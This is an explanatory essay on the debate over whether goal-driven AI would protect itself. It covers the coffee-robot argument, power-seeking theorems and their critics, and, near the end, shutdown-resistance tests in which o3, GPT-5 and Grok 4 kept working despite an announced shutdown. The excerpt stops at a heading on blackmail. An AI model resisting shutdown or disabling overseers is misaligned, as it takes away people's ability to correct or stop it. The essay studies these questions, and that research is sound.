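
Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a position between the two. She agreed it would be easy to build a coffee robot that ignores human values, but could not see why anyone would. She thought a sensible designer would give the robot priorities that put a human life above coffee. Rossi called value alignment fundamental and admitted it was still a research challenge. She was more optimistic about it than Russell, and expected a combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to help.

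Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute answered that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell answered more bluntly, "That's what we are doing, all the time."

One of Russell's examples was Google's photo-labelling software, which in 2015 had labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and his friend as gorillas. As Russell described it, engineers had trained such systems to minimise the total number of errors, which treats every error as equally bad. Mistaking one breed of dog for another then counts as much as a racist insult. The objective implied values that the engineers surely did not hold.

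This answers Rossi's question well, because it shows how decent and competent people come to build misaligned systems. Russell also concluded that there was no hope of working out the right objective in advance and then putting it into the machine. His examples only partly support this, because they show that engineers had chosen crude objectives, and better ones might have avoided the worst of the harm.

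### Facebook's own objective

LeCun then used his employer, Facebook, as an example. He said it had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. He took this to show the need for a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear.

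Russell said LeCun's point supported his own, because Facebook had dropped the objective for being the wrong one. He wrote that the platform was super-powerful, though not super-smart, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. Yet its builders had given it a bad objective, he said. LeCun replied that the story was unremarkable, because people correct side effects whenever they emerge.

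The episode partly supports both Russell and LeCun. If LeCun's account is accurate, capable engineers gave a very influential system a bad objective, a mistake he had said only very stupid people would make. They then replaced the objective, as he had said competent people would. But Facebook's ranking software could not detect that it was about to be changed or resist the change, so the episode is weak evidence about machines that can do both.

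Russell also wrote that people could not switch the system off, because it ran inside a corporation designed to maximise profit. Here the obstacle is shareholders and managers rather than a machine that protects itself. This may be the more common obstacle, since many harmful products stay on sale even when no AI is involved.

### Laws, companies and the climate

LeCun again compared safeguards to the laws that restrain people, and extended the comparison to corporations and governments, which he called superhuman and superintelligent entities. He thought machines would be much easier to control because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only deter people with the threat of punishment. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting its code.

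LeCun admitted that control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change, as LeCun said existential threats must be. He argued that people created corporations to make profits, and that the fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race".

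If climate change counts as an existential threat, it is a strong counterexample to LeCun's claim that such threats have to be designed. It also weakens his comparison with law, since governments had decades of warning and still acted too slowly. The fossil-fuel industry is a weaker analogy for AI, because its companies consist of people, who could have behaved differently, and billions of customers wanted what they sold. LeCun's later comments in the thread do not mention climate change.

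Russell connected the example to what economists call an externality, which is harm to outsiders that a company's accounts leave out. He saw this as the same problem as an incomplete objective. Governments can measure and tax pollution, but he thought they would find it much harder to put a price on software that manipulates what people believe or want. He therefore suggested that machines should leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear. He also suggested that systems dealing with people should generally avoid reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, if the objective is fixed, because such a system will learn to manipulate the person if that raises its score.

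LeCun said this had little to do with existing AI. He wrote that engineers train today's systems in advance and the systems then carry out their task without regard to the objective, so they have no way to depart from it. Nobody, he said, had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, and until someone had at least the beginnings of one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". His description was largely fair in 2019, but it addressed timing, while Russell had asked what would happen if engineers kept the same approach and made the machines more capable.

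### Bengio tries to find the disagreement

Partway through, Bengio summarised the argument more fairly than either side had. LeCun and Zador said it would be stupid to build a drive for dominance into AI systems. Russell replied that dangerous behaviour could arise without one, and they answered that it would also be stupid to leave out rules protecting people. Russell doubted that anyone could write such rules without gaps. Bengio inferred that Russell distrusted the guardian robots because they would be armed and could be misaligned too.

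He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Neither side had given a number, but the suggestion shows how two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to be alarmed. With eight billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million deaths on average.

Bengio also raised a danger that the others had mostly ignored. Even if engineers knew how to make AI safe, a single person might release a dangerous system out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. He said this would not require superintelligence.

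LeCun thought that if people could build an AI system clever enough to escape their control, they could also build an equally powerful one to set the first one's objective. He compared the second system to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces fake data, such as pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell it from real data. Each improves by competing with the other.

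Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, objected that learned judges tend to be biased, which is why a common method of reinforcement learning uses its "critic" only to steady the training and not as the objective. If the discriminator stops learning, the program that makes the pictures will converge on a single kind of picture that fools it. A machine trained to satisfy a fixed judge of good behaviour might likewise find one thing the judge overrates and do it endlessly. LeCun could have answered that the judge would keep learning, but that would require a steady supply of reliable examples of good behaviour, including behaviour that people may not understand.

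This was the most technical exchange in the thread and one of the few in which a reply addressed exactly what the other person had proposed. Bengio liked that under Russell's approach an uncertain machine would avoid actions that might hurt people. He concluded that there was "much more research to do".

Towards the end, LeCun listed four things on which he thought everyone might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
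- Objectives must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, as parents do with children.

He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. This summary of the dispute is generous and mostly accurate, but he wrote that the objective would "somehow" be impossible to modify, and Russell's argument had been about how that could happen.

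The copy of the thread contains no answer from Russell to the four points. Bengio replied that he accepted what LeCun had said but was worried about waiting for bad effects to emerge. He wrote that mistakes stayed limited and local when the agents were "just weak humans". A more capable agent, he argued, could exploit gaps in the rules more easily and do more harm through each one, so society might have little time or warning to react.

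### What they should have been debating

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove mathematical results about instrumental convergence, and found it frustrating to watch the argument before his work was ready. In a review written more than a year later, he called the thread "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. One was that people choose the machine's objective and don't have to choose one that rewards seeking power. He also found a logical slip in the subtitle of their essay. Even if evolution gives animals a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that something that never evolved will lack one.

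Turner's main complaint was that nobody in the debate had asked about probability in the right way. Turner thought the participants should have chosen an environment that represented the real world, stated which objectives they thought a machine might have, and then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan. Those worried about what training produces should instead have asked how likely a machine was to learn to seek power.

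Suppose engineers could give a machine any of a hundred objectives, and gaining power is the best plan for ninety of them. Russell's coffee robot shows only that at least one such objective exists. LeCun was in effect saying that engineers would pick one of the other ten. Deciding between Russell and LeCun would require knowing the real numbers and how well engineers choose, and nobody in the thread offered evidence on either.

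Turner's criticism is right, though a little hard on Bengio, who had at least asked what chance of failure each side would accept. Russell had proved that one kind of machine would protect itself, and LeCun had shown that builders can correct objectives. But as Turner's criticism shows, the thread did not settle which real machines would protect themselves, or whether builders would always correct objectives in time. Russell and LeCun also disagreed about when any of this would matter. Turner did not think the argument had changed many minds.

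### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio changed his mind in 2023. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he had known about the arguments for more than a decade and had read Russell's book in 2019, but had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so distant that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it arrived. He was also working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it hard to believe that the danger was distant. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, he said that progress had been much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and that he began to take the danger seriously when he thought about his children and grandchild.

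The evidence in Bengio's account is the speed of progress, which bears on how soon the danger might come. He had already accepted much of Russell's reasoning in the Facebook thread. His feelings, now or in 2019, are not evidence about whether the danger is real. Wiblin told him that explaining people's views by their motives rarely persuades anyone, since sceptics can just as easily say that worried people have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that people have to answer each argument in turn.

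Bengio's view of the danger also broadened. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argues that an AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people at everything, because it could manipulate or pay them to do what it can't. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of things going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. In 2019, he had used a smaller risk, one in a thousand, to explain why Russell was not satisfied.

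### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023 Bengio and LeCun debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, as part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The physicist Max Tegmark joined Bengio in support, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell joined LeCun in opposition.

LeCun again argued that people would not build unsafe AI, and that if someone misused AI, the good guys would have better AI. He accepted that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were missing. Mitchell did not think it could come that soon, and she called the fears ungrounded speculation that distracted people from present harms. LeCun was therefore relying on engineers to make AI safe, while Mitchell was relying mainly on superintelligence being far off. Bengio said superintelligence might be 5 to 20 years away, and that he had once thought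 it much further off.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for final votes by email. Accounts of the final support range from 61% to 63%, and it is unclear how many people replied.

The drop in support is weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. If 12% of the people on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to 63% because the larger side had more people to lose. Most people who voted afterwards still thought AI research was an existential threat.

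Later that year, LeCun asked on Facebook for experts who did not believe AI would cause extinction to speak up, and Bengio argued with him there, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. LeCun also told *Time* that researchers such as Hinton and Bengio "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe", but that he had thought about it for years and believed there was a way.

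### Should AI have goals at all?

By 2026 LeCun and Bengio each had designs to defend. LeCun told Fortune (2026) that he had left Meta partly because it had decided to focus on language models. Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing what he calls Scientist AI. Both presented their ideas on 5 February at a workshop in Montreal, which *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (aadimnepal, 2026) describes in detail.

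Bengio wanted to start with a predictor that has no goals. It would learn from human writing without treating it as fact. For example, the sentence "the earth is flat" would enter its training data as "someone wrote that the earth is flat", and the predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true. Training would reward the predictor only for how well it explains past data, so it would not encourage predictions made in order to change the world.

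He proposed to measure whether a predictor Q was secretly pursuing a goal with a score that is roughly

G(Q) = P(goal achieved | people use Q) − P(goal achieved | they don't).

If using the predictor makes some goal much more likely, the predictor counts as an agent. Bengio argued that this would almost never happen by accident. If reaching the goal takes 100 correct moves, and random error produces each one with 1% probability, the chance of getting all 100 is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. This rules out luck, but not a training process that pushes every move in the same direction, so he also needs the restrictions on training.

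LeCun presented his planning machine, with hardwired guardrails that apply whenever it chooses an action. He argued that clever prompts could not bypass these guardrails, although they could always bypass a language model's safety training.

Two weeks later, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio said again that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals might give them dangerous drives. LeCun answered him in a post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. "I completely disagree with the whole premise," he wrote, arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe, as Russell also said in Delhi that month, but thought this was because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted machines that "can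 do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails.

The two were partly arguing about different things. LeCun is right that a useful system needs an objective, and Bengio's predictor has one, which is to be accurate. But a weather model can forecast accurately without preferring sunshine to rain, and Bengio wants to keep out preferences of that kind. LeCun's description of language models is also too simple. Bengio thinks they pick up hidden goals both from the human text they learn to predict and from later training on people's ratings. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* says that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as systems get better at planning.

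In his April interview with Wiblin, Bengio said he had put too much emphasis on predictors without goals, when people want agents. His newer idea is to ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to choose actions on that basis. This is much closer to LeCun's planner, which also predicts consequences and rejects unsafe plans.

The remaining difference is how the machine identifies harm. In the earlier hospital robot example, the guardrail covered collisions with people but not a patient's oxygen tube. Bengio's predictor might estimate a 5% chance that crossing the tube would hurt someone, and a rule blocking any action with a risk above 1% would stop the robot even though nobody had thought of tubes. That would be an advantage if the predictor is accurate and people can define harm clearly enough. Bengio claims mathematical guarantees for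 the design, but he had not published the mathematics at the time of the interview.

A listener objected that a system which only answers questions would lose to one that acts directly. In a war, for instance, an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim might lose to an army whose AI shoots. Bengio plans to address this by turning the predictor into an agent, but the listener doubted that such an agent could match systems trained directly to act.

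LeCun and Bengio remain far apart on how soon any of this will matter. Asked in Delhi whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, LeCun answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). Two months later, Bengio asked AI companies not to let systems they could not trust design the next generation, which he thought the companies were already on track to do.

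## Does a machine with a goal protect itself? The mathematics

Russell gave no numbers when he described his coffee robot in the Facebook thread. Suppose that delivering a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that nothing else matters to it, and that there is a 5% chance of someone switching it off before it does. If it leaves that person alone, the expected value is 0.95. If it disables the person first and loses nothing by doing so, the expected value is 1. A robot that chooses the plan with the highest expected value will therefore disable the person.

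The answer is the same for any chance above zero, as Russell said, but only while the attack is free. Zador had objected that people might retaliate, and LeCun that engineers would add a safeguard term. Call the expected cost of retaliation *c* and the safeguard's penalty *k*, both measured in cups of coffee. Disabling the person is now worth 1 − *c* − *k*, so it pays only if

0.05 > *c* + *k*.

If there is a 10% chance that somebody stops the robot in revenge, *c* is 0.1, and the robot leaves the person alone even without a safeguard.

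A penalty for harming people still leaves the robot nonviolent ways to stay on. If it can lock the cupboard that contains its off switch, and the lost time reduces the plan's value by 0.01, the plan is worth 0.99 however large the penalty is.

### A cup every day

LeCun also replied that the drive ends once the robot has delivered the coffee. But suppose the task is daily, with a 5% chance each morning that someone switches the robot off for good before it delivers that day's cup. The robot then delivers the *n*th cup with probability 0.95ⁿ. If the task never ends, the expected total is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 cups, whereas the total grows without limit if nobody can switch the robot off.

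| Task | Cups expected if it leaves the person alone | Cups expected if it disables the person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A cup a day for 10 days | 7.6 | 10 | 2.4 |
| A cup a day for 100 days | 18.9 | 100 | 81.1 |
| A cup a day without end | 19 | unlimited | unlimited |

*c* + *k* has to exceed the gain to deter the robot. A penalty of one cup is enough for a single errand but too small for a ten-day job. The threat of retaliation also deters less over a longer job. If disabling the person carries a 10% risk that someone destroys the robot at once, the robot would still average 90 cups over 100 days, against 18.9 if it doesn't disable the person.

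LeCun's reply therefore holds only for tasks that end, and even then the drive for self-preservation lasts until the task ends. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction and focuses on broad goals because they give a machine reasons to protect itself for much longer.

Engineers could also make the robot value later cups less. If each day's cup is worth 1% less to it than the previous day's, its expected total reward is about 16 from leaving the person alone and 100 from disabling them, so a penalty of 85 for disabling them would be enough to make leaving them alone the better choice.

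The calculation proves that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any survival instinct. But real systems may not be like the robot it assumes, which knows about its off switch, knows how to disable a person and compares every plan by how much coffee it would produce.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument before the dispute began. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with his argument that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. He thought that advanced systems would behave like the rational agents of economics, which choose whatever best serves their goals, and would therefore protect themselves and acquire resources.

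*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this to the common answer that people can always unplug a robot. A robot can't win at chess while unplugged, so if winning is its only goal, it has a reason to prevent unplugging. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because a goal that covers only chess includes no penalty for murder. In terms of the coffee example, *k* is zero and the task has no end.

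By 2016 Omohundro was exasperated. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument and explained it to his friends, but people at his lectures had stood up and screamed at him. The logic is simple, but it does not answer Rossi's question of why anyone would build such a machine.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro's claim covered nearly all goals, not only chess and coffee. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a similarly general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and a later version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They present the work as clarifying the dispute between researchers who expect machines to seek power and those who think this fear comes from treating machines as people. For the second view, they cite LeCun and Zador's essay and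 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the forum copy of the Facebook thread.

Their model is an MDP without a fixed reward. The environment stays the same, and they ask what the best behaviour would be under every possible reward function, meaning every way of assigning a number to each state. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as

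POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward an agent starting there can collect. The discount rate γ measures the agent's patience. It would be 0.99 for the robot whose coffee loses 1% of its value each day. E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't affect it, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

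Turner explains the idea with a small example in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can take some candy now, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps whatever it picks forever. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that has taken the candy can get only one reward, which averages 1/2, while one that has waited can choose the better of two, which averages 2/3. Waiting therefore gives the agent more power.

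Waiting is also the better move under most reward functions. For a patient agent, the best move depends only on which of the three outcomes has the highest reward. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Candy has the highest reward in two of them, so waiting is best in the other four.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes candy best, exchanging the rewards of candy and chocolate produces one that makes waiting best. Each reward function that favours candy is therefore matched with one that favours waiting, and those that make the hug best are left over. Turner and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

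The same reasoning applies if the candy is replaced with being off. Shutdown is a single outcome that an agent can't leave, while a running machine can reach many others. If there are a hundred others, shutdown is the best outcome in only 1 of every 101 cases. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen and surviving leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most are nothing like the game's real score.

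This result goes well beyond the coffee robot example because it counts across all goals instead of considering just one, and the proof does not involve instincts or emotions.

### What the theorems assume

These theorems assume that the agent always makes the best possible move, in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe completely. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares almost entirely about the very long run, like the robot in the last row of the table, so it does not cover a robot that wants to deliver one cup of coffee.

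Moving toward greater power is also not always the best move. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The path to greater power keeps more outcomes open, but it is best for only a third of reward functions because for most goals it is a detour. In an everyday example from Turner's post, someone who has to reach a random point on Earth will usually start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they own a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

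"Most" also has a special meaning here, because Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it. They admit that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. LeCun's argument in the thread was about how designers choose objectives, so counting rearrangements can't settle it.

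They only conjecture in the paper that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads a machine to disempower anyone else. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Turner later sharply criticized how people used his work. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his blog post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the theorems, reward is the agent's goal, but in training it is a signal that strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, and the resulting system may not pursue reward at all.

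He had already tried to loosen the assumption of perfect play. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument can work without it, as long as someone can redirect the agent's choices by changing a setting, such as the reward used in training. Suppose an agent in the candy example makes the best first move 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Averaged over the six orders, it still waits 60% of the time. This addresses the complaint that no real system is perfect, but the argument still counts settings without showing which ones people will use.

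Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, researchers at Google DeepMind, worked on that gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose engineers train a robot in a building where nobody switches it off. A goal that gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the charging dock a reward of 0 is consistent with the training. So is a goal with the two numbers swapped, because training never tested either. In a new building with an off switch, a robot with the first goal would seek shutdown, and one with the second would avoid it.

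The exchange favours staying on because the robot can collect the dock's reward every day but the shutdown reward only once. With a discount of 1% a day, a dock reward of 0.2 a day is worth 20 in total, which is more than a single shutdown reward of 10. In Turner's candy example, by contrast, the agent keeps collecting the reward for whatever it ends up with. How strongly these models favour staying on therefore depends partly on how they represent being off.

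Krakovna and Kramar's result is more relevant to real systems than the original theorem, because it starts from what training leaves undecided. It still assumes that training gives the robot a definite goal that it carries into new situations. As a remedy, the result suggests including shutdown in the training and rewarding the robot for accepting it, because exchanging the two numbers would then no longer fit the training record.

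Turner still worried about AI, but for other reasons. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, from March 2024, he saw no good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat without anyone setting them a large task, but he worried that people would turn such models into agents and instruct them to complete large projects. Russell would recognise this danger, because a large project can last a long time and the instructions may leave things out.

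### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the claim that nearly any goal leads to the same behaviour. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, gathering resources on the way would only delay a machine sent to fetch milk as soon as possible.

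He then imagines a superintelligent machine, Sia, whose desires people have in effect drawn at random. He proves that in a single choice between two acts with different consequences, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The coffee robot's choice has three possible outcomes: it disables the person and delivers the coffee, leaves the person alone and delivers the coffee, or leaves the person alone and gets switched off. If its desires about these outcomes are random too, it is as likely to leave the person alone as to attack, because it may dislike attacking people or have no interest in coffee.

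Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts that differ in this way, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The other two are towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that give her more choices later, which partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. But he does not find a general bias towards survival or resources. For instance, staying alive might leave more to chance than shutting down if Sia's presence makes the world less predictable. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe.

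Gallow's proofs are a good reply to Russell's claim about "any goal whatsoever" in *Vanity Fair*. They are a weaker reply to the coffee example, where the robot's desire is fixed. Gallow admits that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something random, but he sets the point aside. If so, real machines may resemble the coffee robot more than they resemble Sia, though a well-trained one might also have learned to care about the person.

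### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad (2026) extends Gallow's distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that even if many machines would pursue power, they would not necessarily pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about people, or value its task so much that success outweighs any harm. The endless coffee task is an example of the second case, because an unlimited number of cups outweighs any fixed penalty. Thorstad objects that nobody has shown that engineers will build such machines.

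His most original objection concerns the way the theorem counts states. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would easily solve the shutdown problem. But if a clever machine would treat all these states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and it no longer matters much that shutdown is only one state.

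The candy example has the same weakness. Counting ten flavours of candy as separate outcomes gives twelve outcomes in total, only two of which require waiting. Waiting is then best in a sixth of cases instead of two thirds, although the candy has barely changed. Thorstad is right that this is a serious problem for any argument that relies on counting outcomes. It does not affect Russell's robot, which would stay out of Dreamland because there is no coffee there.

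Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular machine by rearranging goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the many more crimes he could commit don't make that preference a matter of luck. Like LeCun, he thinks that goals have causes and that a reasonably well-trained machine would not get its goals by shuffling.

Thorstad supports this with a small test. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the same goal of finding a cure quickly and asked whether it would infect people. It refused on moral grounds. This supports Brooks's objection to Russell, though a model can give the right answer in a conversation without acting on it.

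### Incentives and predictions

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent drops a goal, they reason, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. Their argument challenges Muehlhauser's claim that machines would resist changes to their objectives, and it conflicts with Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving desires.

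The objection works better as a point about what counts as irrational than as a reason to expect machines to cooperate. A coffee robot that compares plans before its engineers arrive will calculate that staying a coffee robot leads to more coffee than becoming a tea robot. If its program picks the plan with the higher number, it will choose to stay a coffee robot. The objection also doesn't apply to shutdown, which stops the robot without giving it a new goal.

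*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of Omohundro's claim. It proves that power is useful for a wide range of goals in several precise senses, but also that some pairs of options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. One option might give a machine more money and another more freedom, so its choice would depend on its goal. The paper argues that such results are more useful for prediction if machines will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The retaliation Zador described would be little threat to a machine with that much power.

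*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) tries to avoid counting goals. It treats people's ability to overrule a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal is, and derives the direction of the incentive without assuming how likely different goals are. This avoids Gallow's objection to assumptions about randomly chosen goals, but the paper concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For the coffee robot, its argument would establish that the 5% chance of being switched off counts as a loss, but not whether that loss is larger than *c* + *k*.

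## Does a machine with a goal protect itself? Tests on language models

In 2019 nobody could test Russell's claim on a capable machine, because existing systems did narrow jobs and could not represent an off switch. By 2025 companies were selling language models that could run commands, read email and plan several steps ahead. Researchers could therefore give a model a task, tell it that it would be shut down and see what it did.

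There are at least three possible explanations for a model resisting shutdown, and they predict different test results. Russell's is that staying on helps the model complete its task. LeCun and Zador allowed only for a self-preservation drive that someone had built in. The third, which neither side discussed in the 2019 thread, is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional computers trying to stay alive.

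| Explanation | When a model should resist | What should end the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| A means to the task | When shutdown would interrupt its work | Finishing or cancelling the task, or ranking shutdown above it |
| A built-in drive | Whenever it faces shutdown, whatever its task | Training that removes the drive |
| Imitation | When the situation resembles ones in which people or fictional AIs resist | Different training text, or a different role |

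They can also overlap. A model might imitate a fictional computer that protects itself in order to complete a mission.

### The maths problems

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that published its first results in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

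Instructions made a large difference. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3's rate fell to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its work only lowered the rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for the same phrase, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97%. The most likely reason is where the instruction appeared. Palisade tested it both in the user's message, which Thorstad's figures refer to, and in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. If placement explains the difference, a sentence that works in one place can fail in another, which is a problem for anyone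 who wants to use it as a safeguard.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) looked for a simpler explanation. They were part of a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, and they ran several versions of the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, which was a stricter standard than Palisade's.

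| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| They tell the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| They rank shutdown above everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model also learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

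OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. 1,000 runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. They concluded that the models had received ambiguous instructions and that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive.

This counts against a built-in drive, but it is close to what Russell predicted for his coffee robot. The last row of the table also supports LeCun's reply that the drive would end once the errand was done. The sentence that ranks shutdown above everything else works like a safeguard term whose penalty outweighs the value of finishing.

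In the comments under the post, one reader said the models were following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, and that nobody could write a separate instruction against every harmful plan that might follow from it. One of the investigators worried more about a model with lasting goals of its own, which the experiment had found no evidence of. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task it has just been given was less worrying to the investigator, because people can limit such a task in words. The reader answered that the danger is much the same if every new task gives the model the same reason to stay on. This answer describes Russell's position fairly, but it doesn't show that instructions will fail.

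The models may also not have treated the shutdown as real. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning included a question about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the instructions told it to allow shutdown, this question appeared in 89% of the remaining failures. One investigator compared the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game.

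Palisade accepted that ambiguity might play a part but said it "can't be the whole explanation", since its own stricter wording had not eliminated the behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and found it less effective than their own. The two teams therefore agree that clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance, and disagree mainly about what to infer from the remaining resistance. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week independent replication and raises the question of whether resistance would return under greater pressure even with clear instructions.

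Thorstad also cautions that this was a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance, but that depends on which runs one looks at. GPT-5 and o3 complied when told to allow shutdown, but usually resisted when they weren't told to. Russell was concerned with the second case, where a machine's instructions leave something out.

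### Blackmail in a fictional company

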